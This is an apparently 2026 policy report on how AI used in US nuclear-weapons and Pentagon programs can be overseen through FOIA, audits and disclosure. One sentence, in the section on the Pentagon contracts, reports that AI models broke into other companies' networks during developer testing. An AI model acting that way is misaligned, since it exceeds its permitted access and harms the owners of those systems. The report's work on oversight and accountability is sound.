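The policy excludes most scientific research but explicitly includes the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on November 24, 2025, to speed up science with AI. The executive order that set it up, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, secure cloud services and scientific data into a single platform. The department will use the platform to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

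The order requires the energy secretary to report to the president once a year, through the White House science adviser and the director of OMB. The first report was due by November 24, 2026. Each report must cover the platform's status, progress in connecting the laboratories, who is using the platform, research results, the scope and outcomes of partnerships with companies, and any further authority or help the department needs.

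The part on partnerships could provide information that the Venado announcements did not, such as which AI companies supply the laboratories and for what purpose. But the order does not require the report to cover tests, errors, misuse or incidents, so the department could comply by reporting only successes. The department could also publish the report or send it to Congress, but the order does not require it to do either.

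The executive order's examples of priority fields for the Genesis Mission include biotechnology, critical materials and nuclear energy, but not nuclear weapons. Of the 26 research challenges the department later published for the program, seven focus on nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* (2026). Three of the seven deal with outside threats: detecting nuclear attacks, tracing radioactive material to its source, and spotting signs of proliferation. The other four would use AI in the American weapons program to search old records of classified experiments and weapons tests, schedule and steer new experiments, help with safety planning at hazardous facilities, and speed up the handoff from weapons designers to manufacturers. Livermore, Los Alamos and the department's headquarters did not respond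 to the magazine's requests for comment.

NNSA has been blunter than the department. One week after the order, NNSA (2025) asked AI developers, cloud providers, universities and think tanks how they could help it build and run AI on classified systems. It said its part in Genesis included "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines". Neither Los Alamos nor OpenAI had mentioned this aim when they announced their partnership ten months earlier. NNSA also said it wanted to develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering", but did not define "self-improving". The term could refer to a model that engineers retrain on new experimental results, or to something much more autonomous, and the two would need very different safeguards.

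Responses to this request were due on January 23, 2026. A request for information shows what an agency would like, which may differ from what it ends up buying. Companies can ask the government to keep their responses confidential.

NNSA's first Genesis work will run on the cloud environment that the agency announced with Amazon Web Services on June 30, 2026. NNSA called it the first cloud with enterprise authorization to process Secret Restricted Data. Unlike Venado, a single machine at Los Alamos, the cloud is supposed to connect all of NNSA's laboratories, plants and sites so that designers and manufacturers can share tools for engineering, simulation and data analysis.

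NNSA did not say whether a frontier model would run in the cloud. If one does, and it can draw on data from several sites, the need-to-know rule will become harder to enforce. NNSA wrote that the cloud maintains "boundaries" between the organizations that use it, but did not describe them. Because the cloud is a system for classified data, neither the AI inventory nor the generative AI policy covers it. The yearly Genesis report may well describe it, but that report goes to the president.

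### Livermore and the argument over oversight

Lawrence Livermore announced in July 2026 that it would lead ten projects in the first phase of Genesis and take part in 19 more, according to Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group that monitors the laboratory. The ten include work on particle physics, laser experiments, fusion targets, new materials and automated experiments. The group complains that the laboratory did not disclose how much money each project would get, which buildings it would use, or whether it would need new construction, more power or more hazardous material.

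Tri-Valley CAREs believes that Genesis could weaken public oversight even if nobody intends it to. People who live near the laboratory learn about its work from environmental reviews, safety analyses, cleanup reports and meeting minutes. If the reasoning behind that work moves into classified datasets, proprietary software and the outputs of internal models, residents will learn less from those documents. AI may also speed up the weapons work without speeding up public review.

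The group's most convincing example concerns safety paperwork. An AI tool might summarize a requirement wrongly or rely on an outdated record, and workers might then enter a hazardous area with the wrong protective equipment. Safety planning is one of the seven national security challenges, so the department intends to use AI for it. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, made a related point about using AI to assess possible attacks when he told Scientific American that many people treat AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth". The department's labeling rule might have helped readers of a safety analysis see which parts a model had written, but it does not bind the contractors who run the laboratories.

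Other parts of the argument are weaker. Tri-Valley CAREs infers that most of Livermore's AI work must be weapons-related because about 89 percent of the laboratory's requested budget for fiscal 2027 is for nuclear weapons activities. That doesn't follow, since several of the ten projects look like ordinary physics or materials science. The group's other claim, that such projects strengthen the staff and computers that weapons work depends on, is more plausible. The group cites no case in which AI has caused a safety error at Livermore or replaced a document that the public used to receive. The laboratory's existing environmental and safety duties also still apply when a model does some of the analysis.

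The group wants the department and the laboratory to disclose each project's scope, funding, location, participating companies and connections to classified programs. It notes that both have accepted the need for human oversight and careful validation, and it wants them to set specific standards for when staff may and may not use AI, who independently verifies its results, and who is accountable for a bad recommendation.

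Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, worries about falling behind. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that he told an Amazon conference, on the day of the cloud announcement, that his job in Genesis was "to run the dark side of that". He said that NNSA had been the world's leading customer for high-performance computing for 30 years and could influence what the industry built. In AI, he said, private investment is so much larger that the government "can no longer set the pace", and an agency that takes five to seven years to buy a system will get an obsolete one. He compared AI to a river in which companies travel down the middle, where the current is fastest, while agencies that build their own separate systems drift toward the banks.

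Williams has a good case for buying quickly. A laboratory stuck with a model from 2025 would be using a much weaker tool than its staff could get at home, and probably one that makes more mistakes. But FedScoop does not report him objecting to disclosure. If anything, fast procurement makes frequent reporting more important, because a laboratory could adopt a model and replace it between yearly inventories. The department already has to gather much of the relevant information for the president's Genesis report, and publishing an unclassified version would probably not delay any purchases.

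## The freedom-of-information lawsuit over Pentagon AI contracts

The AI inventory and the Genesis report contain only what officials decided to ask for. Under FOIA, outsiders can request a particular document and sue if an agency withholds it. The best-documented attempt to get military AI contracts this way is a lawsuit by The Intercept, an investigative news outlet. The lawsuit concerns the Defense Department's contracts, not NNSA's, and they are separate from OpenAI's arrangement with Los Alamos. But OpenAI is a party to both, and anyone who requested the Los Alamos documents would face some of the same obstacles.

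### What was public before the lawsuit

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO 2025). Officials said little about how they would test the companies' models. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's former Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that officials should have been more straightforward about working with the four companies to understand their testing. He said that when he ran the center, he would withhold anything sensitive but still talk about testing, because "I owe it to people to talk about this".

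Public spending records were not much help either. HigherGov, a service that compiles federal contract data, lists a potential value of $1,999,999 for OpenAI's agreement, about a hundredth of the announced $200 million. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reported that the government had committed about $2 million under it. So the $200 million was the most the Pentagon might spend, and a poor measure of how much work OpenAI was doing.

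Poulson also described a separate $3.5 million contract under which OpenAI trained US Cyber Command staff to use AI. Almost nobody had noticed it, and viewing the record required a government login. People are unlikely to file a FOIA request for a contract they don't know exists.

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the military use its models on classified networks. It defended the deal the next day in a post titled *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), using the administration's name for the Defense Department. On March 2 it added that new contract language explicitly ruled out domestic surveillance of Americans. But when reporters asked for specific contract language, a spokesperson sent only links to earlier public statements, according to The Intercept. Readers could see only the passages OpenAI had chosen to publish, not the surrounding clauses that might have qualified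 or weakened them.

### The 400 pages

The Intercept sued with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. On September 8, 2026, The Intercept published two articles about the results. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The pages include the four companies' original 2025 contracts and later amendments. The outlet linked to copies of key documents so readers can check its quotations.

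Earlier requesters had done worse. The Intercept (2019) reported that the Pentagon had found 5,000 pages about Google's role in Project Maven, a program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and had claimed they were exempt from disclosure. More recently, the Air Force answered a request about a generative AI test with whole pages of redactions, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test*.

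The contracts describe a closer relationship than the announcement did. Under an "information sharing" provision in all four, the Pentagon could give the companies test datasets, briefings on military operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on the department's AI strategy and brief it on their models' performance and what they expected future models to do. Google was also to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. Company engineers and policy experts would join military staff in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis.

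Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that this appeared to be the first explicit account of how far the companies and the Pentagon were collaborating. She described company engineers as working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The quoted contract language supports part of this description, since it mentions refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, and includes "warfighting" as one aim of the prototypes. But a contract shows what the parties planned, not which systems the engineers built or how the military used them.

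The contracts also cover safety, but they rely mainly on the companies, which were to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to predict what might go wrong with their next models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, called this a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessments instead. She pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing.

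Her objection is a good one if the forecasts are the only check. A developer knows things about its unreleased models that nobody else does, so its forecasts are useful, but it also has a product to sell. The published passages do not show whether anyone independent reviews the forecasts, but they indicate that such forecasts should exist, so a requester could ask for them next.

The redactions cover some of the most useful passages. As the project grew, the Pentagon added items to the list of what the companies had to deliver, but it blacked out the descriptions of those items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. A February 27, 2026, amendment to OpenAI's contract allows the company to embed engineers with military units, including combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations). The Pentagon redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section.

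That section could describe how OpenAI monitors the military's use of its models, how the military supervises OpenAI, or something else. Anyone verifying OpenAI's public claims about its safety software and cleared staff would probably start there.

None of the documents released for Google and xAI has a comparable section. However, the Pentagon had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may contain oversight terms.

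### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The second article, by Biddle, is about a clause in amendment P00003 to OpenAI's contract. The amendment's list of deliverables includes testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". It defines these models as ones that are designed for national security uses and have "minimal refusal rates". The consumer version of ChatGPT, by contrast, declined to help rank targets for drone strikes.

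The request covered only final, signed contracts and explicitly excluded drafts. Nothing in the release was marked as a draft. The Pentagon had also released a separate form, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, 2026, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

Before publishing, the reporters asked the government whether the clause was in the final agreement. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

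Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested the document might be a draft, but said he was unsure what it was or why the government had released it. He promised a full explanation but later stopped replying. Days later, the Justice Department lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

OpenAI was more definite. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates.'" He said the Pentagon proposed the wording and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". His denial is narrower than OpenAI's because it covers only active contracts and that exact phrase, though he may just have been choosing his words carefully.

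The contract for classified networks could have helped resolve this. The parties signed it on February 27, three weeks after the P00003 form, and it has the same heading about testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models". But the Pentagon redacted everything below the heading.

### What the released papers can prove

Both sides accept that the Pentagon at one point asked for the wording, because OpenAI itself says the department proposed it. OpenAI probably also agreed to do some work on special national security models, since the heading remains in the later contract. How the final text defines those models is unknown.

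It is harder to judge whether OpenAI ever accepted the clause. Its account can be right only if at least two texts carried the number P00003, the February 6 form refers to the later one, the Pentagon released the wrong one, and the government's lawyer then confirmed it by mistake. None of these is far-fetched, since contract negotiators often trade several drafts under one number, and a lawyer might confirm a document by looking at the file the client had sent.

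The signed form, the wording of the request and the lawyer's first answer are evidence on the other side. The disputed language also appears in two of the released documents, so the Pentagon would have had to release more than one by mistake. The timing of the reversal is weak evidence either way. OpenAI may have alerted the Pentagon to a real mistake or asked it to disown an embarrassing clause, and an outsider would have seen the same thing in both cases.

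OpenAI's denial is probably true, because it is specific and the company would be taking a large risk by lying about a contract that a court case could still make public. But this is a guess about OpenAI's incentives, and the public still cannot check the denial against the signed contract.

People also disagree about what the clause would have meant. Khlaaf told Biddle that it likely referred to "little or no safeguards on the model". But the Pentagon may only have wanted fewer refusals of legitimate requests, such as an intelligence analyst asking for a summary of a bomb-making manual, while relying on contract terms or monitoring to prevent abuse. The unredacted text fits both readings because it does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing. It also does not show that OpenAI built such a model.

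If OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon released the most revealing passage in the release by accident. A correct response would presumably have left out the draft, and the Pentagon might well have blacked out the final wording, as it did in the February 27 contract. The public would then have obtained the phrase "OpenAI Mission Models" through FOIA without any explanation of it.

### Where the case stands

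In September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for the correct version of P00003 and for the Google and xAI agreements for classified networks. The Pentagon had announced such agreements with eight companies on May 1, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Five of the companies (Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection) were not parties to the 2025 contracts. News coverage of the dispute, such as TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, seems to have died down by mid-September. By late November there was no sign that the government had released the missing documents or that a judge had ruled on the redactions.

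A judge could still change the outcome, because in a FOIA lawsuit the agency must justify what it withholds, and the judge can read the unredacted pages in private to check that justification. Announcements and inventories don't get this review. Judges usually defer to agencies on national security, though, so the plaintiffs may have a better chance of obtaining passages withheld for commercial reasons.

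Courts have also not settled whether an agency can take back a document it released by mistake. In July 2025 a federal district court in Washington let the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives do so in *Gun Owners of America v. ATF*, according to a summary of recent rulings by the American Society of Access Professionals (2026). Everything the bureau had meant to redact was properly exempt, and another law prohibited disclosure of most of it. The court had to explain why an appeals court decision from earlier that year did not control the case, which the summary says it did "with some difficulty", and the losing side has appealed. The Intercept has not reported any government demand to return the OpenAI document, which is already online.

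Future contracts may produce better records of refusals. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates to carry out a White House policy on political neutrality in AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. Under that policy, a vendor that resells another company's model may have to disclose any extra controls it places on the model's answers, such as filters, standing instructions or further training. Such records could answer questions like the one raised in the OpenAI dispute. But the policy exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. Venado and the Pentagon's classified networks can therefore stay outside it.

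### The same request at NNSA

The Pentagon signed its AI contracts itself, so nobody could dispute that they were government records, and The Intercept's lawyers could focus on redactions. If Triad signed the license for OpenAI's models at Los Alamos, someone who requested it from NNSA might first have to fight over whether FOIA applied to it.

NNSA would have more trouble refusing to confirm or deny that the arrangement exists, because it has announced that OpenAI's models run on Venado. Agencies sometimes respond that way when a yes or no would reveal a secret, but courts are reluctant to accept it once the government has officially acknowledged the fact.

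Redactions would probably be at least as extensive as the Pentagon's, since descriptions of the work might contain Restricted Data as well as commercial secrets. A mistaken release would also be easier to undo, because the court in the ATF case relied heavily on a separate law that prohibited disclosure, and the Atomic Energy Act prohibits disclosure of Restricted Data.

A requester might do better to leave the license aside and ask for records that federal officials must have written or signed:

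- The memorandum on further cooperation that OpenAI and the Energy Department signed in December 2025. The department is a party, so its copy is plainly a government record.
- The federal approval for Venado to process classified data. NNSA could withhold the security details, but the date might survive, and it could settle the conflicting accounts of Venado's move.
- Letters between NNSA's Los Alamos office and the operating contractor about the purchase or the use of the model, if there are any. NNSA would hold these even if the contractor kept the license.

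Subcontract data might also help. Federal rules require main contractors to report most subcontracts above a modest value to a public database, except for classified information, so a license for OpenAI's models could in principle appear there. But the database is not very reliable. Poulson found that it still contained two fake $1 subcontracts to OpenAI, which a security researcher had inserted to demonstrate a weakness.

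Even a successful request would take time. The Intercept published the 2025 contracts about 14 months after the Pentagon announced them, and the February 2026 amendment after about six months. That is quick for a FOIA lawsuit over military records but slow for finding out which model is in use. Contract terms change less often than models, so a rule about who may read the logs could still be in force when it becomes public.

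### What NNSA already publishes

Documents in NNSA's online reading room are available without a freedom-of-information request. The Department of Energy last updated the room in August 2026, and it now includes performance evaluation reports through fiscal 2025. In these reports, NNSA grades the contractor's work over the year, and the grades help determine the contractor's fee. The latest reports cover October 2024 through September 2025, and OpenAI's model arrived at Los Alamos during that period.

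Unlike in a press release, NNSA has a reason to record failures in these reports, because it can pay a contractor less for them. If a laboratory's AI project ran late or broke a security rule, the report is one of the few regular public documents in which a federal official might criticize it. But each report covers a whole laboratory, including construction, warhead work and safety, so a single AI system could easily get no more than a sentence. An AI project could have gone wrong even if the report didn't mention AI.

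The evaluation plans, which NNSA also posts, may be more revealing because NNSA uses them to tell contractors in advance what they will be graded on. A plan that rewarded a laboratory for adopting AI quickly but set no goal for checking the results would show something about NNSA's priorities before any problem arose.

The Energy Department's generative AI policy does not bind contractors. The department usually makes a directive binding on an operating contractor by adding it to a list in the contract, so the operating contracts and their amendments are also worth checking for AI rules. If NNSA imposed such rules on Los Alamos this way, the amendment to Triad's contract could appear in the reading room, where anyone could read it without filing a request.

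## Audits by the Energy Department's inspector general

The Energy Department's inspector general can demand records from NNSA, while a person who files a FOIA request has to name the right records and wait for officials to decide what to release. In March 2026 the inspector general's office published an audit of how operating contractors categorize their subcontracts. The auditors picked 30 fixed-price subcontracts at Triad, which runs Los Alamos, and found one in the wrong category, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). They were checking price terms, and there is no sign that the sample included an AI license. But they were reviewing the kind of procurement files that a contractor may own and that FOIA may not reach.

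### What auditors can demand and what they must publish

The office gets most of its powers from the Inspector General Act of 1978, which entitles it to the department's records and lets it subpoena documents from outsiders. Its authority covers every department program and the related activities of anyone with a department contract, grant or other agreement. An auditor could therefore ask Triad for OpenAI's license, the logs from Venado and any incident reports, and subpoena OpenAI's side of the correspondence. A cleared auditor conducting an official audit would normally meet the need-to-know requirement for classified records.

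The energy secretary cannot stop an audit, but the defense secretary can stop one to protect national security. In this respect, the laboratories that design nuclear weapons are easier to audit than the military units that deploy them.

Employees, contractors and members of the public can also report problems to the office's hotline, which received 4,465 contacts between October 2025 and March 2026. Staff judged 387 worth evaluating. Over the same period, they referred 143 complaints to department managers or other bodies and 52 to the office's own auditors and investigators. A weapons scientist who distrusted a model's answers could contact the hotline without going through the laboratory, although the office might refer the complaint back to management.

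After an audit, managers respond to the findings and the office sends its report to the energy secretary. Twice a year it also reports to Congress through the secretary, who can add comments but cannot change the text. If the office finds an especially serious problem, it can write a letter that the secretary must forward to Congress within seven days.

The office normally has to post its reports online, but it cannot publish information that a law or executive order protects. It can remove passages or withhold a whole report. But it must disclose in its semiannual report that it has closed a review without making it public. For October 2025 through March 2026, it reported no audits or inspections closed in this way. So it probably did not complete a secret audit of Venado in those six months, though it could have been working on one.

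The office withheld 30 notices about cybersecurity weaknesses in that period but published a table showing how many each part of the department received. NNSA received six, with 19 new recommendations, and had 22 recommendations open at the end of March. Readers can't tell what the weaknesses were, but they can see whether the number of open recommendations falls in later reports.

### How the office chooses its subjects

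Congress requires some audits, such as those of the department's financial statements. The inspector general's office chooses others based on risks, earlier findings, complaints and congressional interest. It issued 27 reports in the six months to March 2026, of which 15 were about financial statements or contractors' costs and none had AI in its title.

The office has some incentive to choose audits that find money. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *2026 Performance Plan* (2026) sets a target for its audits and investigations of at least a dollar in questioned costs, recoveries or savings for every dollar the office spends. An audit of a chatbot's safeguards would probably produce none of these. But the target applies to the office as a whole, and auditors questioned $247 million in costs in six months, so the office can meet it even if some audits save nothing.

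Of the inspector general's routine audits, the yearly cybersecurity review comes closest to AI, but it covers only unclassified systems. The most recent is the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026). For classified computers, federal law lets the head of the department choose who does the yearly security evaluation. Los Alamos therefore took Venado out of the inspector general's regular review when it moved the machine to a classified network. The office can still choose to audit Venado.

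### An office without a confirmed head

KJZZ's *Project 2025 co-author considered as top Interior Department watchdog* (2026) reports that President Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general in the first week of his second term. Teri Donaldson, who was still signing reports as the Energy Department's inspector general in December 2024, was apparently one of them. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the firings were illegal because Trump had not given Congress 30 days' notice with his reasons, but she did not reinstate the inspectors general who had sued.

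Sarah Nelson, the office's assistant inspector general for management, has since performed the inspector general's duties without Senate confirmation, and was still signing reports in May 2026. Her title suggests that she came from inside the office rather than from politics. Still, any acting head knows that the last group of inspectors general was fired. One of the nine objectives in her office's performance plan is to "implement Presidential policies". That may only mean following government-wide rules on things like hiring, but it is an awkward goal for an office that is supposed to be independent.

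The office told Congress that between October 2025 and March 2026 the department did not interfere with the office's independence or deny it funding. The office has also continued to publish criticism, finding in March 2026 that the department had spent about $183 million on a small-reactor project without achieving key results. But that project collapsed before Trump returned to office, so the report is weak evidence that the inspector general would criticize a program this administration favors, such as AI.

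A permanent inspector general might not settle these doubts. At a November 2026 hearing on the Interior Department's nominee, Martin Heinrich, a Democratic senator from New Mexico, complained that Trump had largely filled inspector general vacancies with political allies, KJZZ reported.

Money does not seem to be the office's main constraint. Its budget was $86 million in both fiscal 2024 and 2025, and the administration requested $90 million for 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025). A White House budget document in OpenOMB's *Office of the Inspector General* shows an estimated $94.9 million in unspent funds carried over from earlier years.

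The inspector general's office may not have enough qualified auditors. It oversees a department with more than 124,000 contractor employees, and its 2026 plan does not give the size of its staff or how many auditors hold Q clearances or understand AI. The department as a whole lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025, but that figure does not show how many left the inspector general's office. The office can hire outside firms and has used the accounting firm KPMG for several audits.

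### The 2024 audit of AI in intelligence work

The inspector general has published one audit specifically about AI in secret work, *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024, DOE-OIG-25-07). It examined the department's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence, which is separate from NNSA. The Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023, enacted in December 2022, set deadlines for intelligence agencies to adopt AI and required their inspectors general to check progress within two years.

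The auditors tested 13 of the act's requirements. The department was mainly responsible for two of them:

- It had to name a senior official to lead its AI work in intelligence. It met this requirement, and the official became chief AI officer for intelligence in February 2024.
- It had to report to Congress on its efforts to develop, acquire and use AI in intelligence. The report was due on June 21, 2023, and the department had not submitted it when the auditors finished in October 2024.

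The other 11 were mainly the responsibility of the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies. The director had completed only one, giving agency heads more freedom to fund prototypes. The unfinished items included policies on acquiring and using AI, guidance on certifying software, and a plan for recruiting AI specialists. So most of the failures in the audit were not the Energy Department's fault.

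Besides learning whether officials had met deadlines, the auditors heard from the intelligence office's chief information officer, who said his or her staff had no experience implementing AI and had concentrated on securing the network. The office had no AI policy of its own and planned to rely on ordinary computer controls. It also had outdated equipment and too little money in the fiscal 2025 budget to fully implement AI.

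One line in the audit concerns NNSA directly. The intelligence office had worked with NNSA to "enable work with restricted data on accredited computer systems that host AI models". The auditors published this seven weeks before Los Alamos announced its partnership with OpenAI. They did not identify the models, computers or companies involved, and the models may have had nothing to do with OpenAI. But the line shows that the two offices were already preparing to use AI with nuclear secrets, and it appeared in a document that few people would read for news about the weapons program.

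The office could publish the audit because it had mostly checked whether officials followed a public law. Whether the department sent a report to Congress is not secret, even if the report's contents are. The auditors did not name the AI tools in use or explain what analysts did with them.

The auditors worked at headquarters, interviewed federal staff and read documents, but did not test any AI system. They also excluded AI that other intelligence agencies pay the national laboratories to develop, which could be a substantial share of the laboratories' intelligence work.

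The intelligence office accepted all three recommendations: send Congress the overdue report, keep working on its funding needs, and train its officials in AI. It promised the report by the end of February 2025. None of the three was on the inspector general's list of unfinished recommendations in March 2026, so the department has probably carried them out.

### The 2025 finding on AI governance

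Each year the inspector general must list the department's most serious management challenges. The December 2025 list, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (DOE-OIG-26-05), includes AI as a department-wide challenge. The office wrote that the department "should establish a comprehensive governance framework" for developing and deploying new technologies that addresses how to build on the national laboratories' work. It also wanted better-organized data, with common standards and a catalog covering the whole department.

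MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that the department "lacks" such a framework, which is a reasonable inference but stronger than what the office wrote. The office also noted that the department was drafting an AI strategy and compliance plan, with a framework for governance and risk management. Less than two weeks later, the department approved its policy on generative AI, which does not bind contractors.

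The inspector general's office did not assess AI in weapons work, and its finding on AI barely applies to NNSA. It named the department's chief information officer as the primary office for the AI challenge, and named NNSA under other challenges, including plutonium production, the theft of intellectual property and contract oversight. A department-wide framework could in principle cover NNSA, but the inspector general's examples of AI in use were about energy systems, permits, the electric grid and critical infrastructure.

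The same report's cybersecurity findings are a reason to doubt that a framework from headquarters would change much at the weapons laboratories. Some sites took direction on cybersecurity from the federal offices that oversee them but not from the chief information officer. Some resisted the officer's efforts as "unfunded mandates", and various contractors were still using outdated security requirements. The inspector general did not name the sites, but if weapons laboratories were among them, they might treat AI rules the same way.

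The management challenges report summarizes other work and is not itself an audit. The only AI audit it lists for further reading is the 2024 audit on intelligence. As of late November 2026, the office does not seem to have published the next edition, for fiscal 2027, but last year's came out in mid-December.

### The audit the office withheld

On May 28, 2026, the DOE Office of Inspector General issued an audit of how the department governs its cybersecurity and information technology (DOE-OIG-26-36). The office withheld the report because it contained controlled unclassified information, and instead published a short highlights document, *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026). KPMG had done the audit and made 11 recommendations, which the department accepted.

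The highlights are specific enough to show that the department has problems with basic controls, but not where they are.

| What the highlights disclose | What a reader would also need to know |
|---|---|
| Some contracts, policies or requirements are out of date, including standard terms for contractors and subcontractors. | Is Triad's contract one of them? Which terms are missing for companies that supply software? |
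| The department does not have a comprehensive inventory of its information systems. | Which offices' systems are missing? Did KPMG look at classified systems? |
| The department has not fully set up its program for monitoring risks. | Which risks does nobody monitor? Is AI one of them? |
| The department needs to check that data from its offices is complete and accurate. | Which offices sent unreliable data? |
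| The department plans to act on all 11 recommendations. | What are the deadlines? |

The first finding matters most for frontier models because an AI company could supply a laboratory as a subcontractor. In 2022, GAO found a gap in how NNSA contractors oversee their subcontractors. KPMG's finding could mean that this gap remains, or it could concern other parts of the department. The highlights do not mention NNSA or AI.

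The office had some reason to withhold the full report. A file name left in the published document includes "ISVI", the government's abbreviation for information about vulnerabilities in computer systems. Attackers could use a list of weaknesses that the department has yet to fix, but they would learn much less from the number of outdated contracts or the deadlines for new ones.

Someone could request the full report under FOIA, since the controlled label alone does not exempt it from disclosure. The highlights file contains the full report's section headings as bookmarks, including one for the audit's scope and methodology. That section might be enough to show whether KPMG examined NNSA or any classified system.

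### What an audit of Venado could establish

It is unclear whether the inspector general's office plans to audit a commercial model on a classified network. The office tracks how closely it follows its approved list of audits, but its 2026 performance plan does not name those audits. Its next semiannual report should list every audit issued between April and September 2026, including any kept secret.

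An inspector general's audit could check claims that outsiders cannot currently verify. OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" at the national laboratories. An auditor could ask who does the reviewing, how many proposals they have considered and rejected, and whether the review includes work on warheads. The answers could probably appear in an unclassified report, since they involve no weapon design. The auditor could also compare the conversation logs with the list of approved uses.

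The auditor would need rules by which to judge the laboratory's conduct. The 2024 audit could take the form it did because Congress had set specific duties with deadlines. Venado may have no such AI rules, or only secret ones. An auditor could still use the license, the rules on Restricted Data and the department's security orders. But if none of these requires Los Alamos to test a model before giving it classified data, the laboratory could pass an audit without doing any tests. The office could recommend such a requirement, as it did for department-wide governance.

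Audits are also slow. The intelligence audit took ten months from start to publication. The withheld audit may have taken around two years, since its project number suggests it began in fiscal 2024.

Publishing an audit lets outsiders see whether the problem gets fixed, though it does not guarantee a fix. At the end of March 2026 the office listed 233 recommendations that the department had accepted but not carried out. Two came from an August 2023 audit of unclassified cybersecurity at Los Alamos, and one, about beryllium contamination at a weapons plant in Tennessee, dated from 2007. The department must also report on unfinished recommendations each year in its *GAO-IG Act Required Reporting*, which accompanies its budget request.

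## The Government Accountability Office and Congress

The Energy Department's yearly list of unfinished recommendations also includes those from GAO, Congress's auditor. By the department's count, GAO issued 92 reports involving the department in fiscal 2025, while the department's inspector general issued 39. Some of the 92 covered the whole government, and 60 required no corrective action from the department.

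Presidents have little power over GAO. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove one, by impeachment or joint resolution. Orice Williams Brown was acting comptroller general in July 2026.

### How an audit of NNSA begins

GAO can evaluate a federal program on its own initiative, and must do so if either chamber orders it or a committee with jurisdiction asks. Congress can also require a review by statute. Several of GAO's NNSA reviews began with a short provision in a committee report, the document in which a committee explains a bill. Committee reports are not law, but GAO gives such provisions the same high priority as requirements in statutes. Requests from committee leaders come next, and those from individual members come last. A member who wanted an audit of Venado would therefore do better to persuade a committee to seek one than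 to request it alone.

GAO traces its review of NNSA's big construction projects to a Senate committee report on a version of the fiscal 2023 defense bill. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* says the Senate ordered the review in the act itself. The difference matters because a committee can start a review like this without getting a law through both chambers, and a later committee could end it just as easily.

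GAO reviews can take years. In 2023, a Senate committee asked GAO to review NNSA's plans for its science facilities, and GAO published the review in July 2026. If a committee asked for a review of frontier models today and it took as long, it would be published in late 2029.

### What GAO can see and what it can publish

Agencies must give GAO the records it needs, and GAO can sue an agency that refuses. The law makes exceptions, including for some intelligence records. GAO has to protect an agency's records as strictly as the agency does.

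GAO can also examine many contractors' records, because federal contracts often include a clause that allows it. The clause does not always apply to subcontractors, so a company that sold Triad a fixed-price license for an AI model may never have agreed to it. GAO could still ask Triad for its copy of the license.

Before GAO publishes a report on sensitive work, it gives the agency a draft, and officials identify anything that must stay secret. GAO can then send a full classified report to cleared readers and publish a shorter version. It also issues restricted reports on sensitive but unclassified subjects, and the numbers of these reports end in "SU". The Energy Department's list includes three of them and gives their titles and the status of their recommendations.

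One of the three reports covers how federal agencies manage risks from their information technology suppliers. In December 2020, GAO published a version that replaced the names of 23 agencies with random numbers. It shows that 14 of the agencies had adopted none of the seven practices GAO recommended, but doesn't identify them. The department has considered its own recommendation from that audit complete since June 2021, but GAO still counted it as open in October 2025, and the public doesn't know what they disagree about.

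A public version of an audit of AI at the weapons laboratories could use the same method. GAO might report that two of the three laboratories tested a model before giving it classified data, without naming the one that did not. Officials could object that three laboratories are too few to keep that one anonymous, but the finding would still give readers information about safeguards that no announcement has provided.

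### Exact figures on construction

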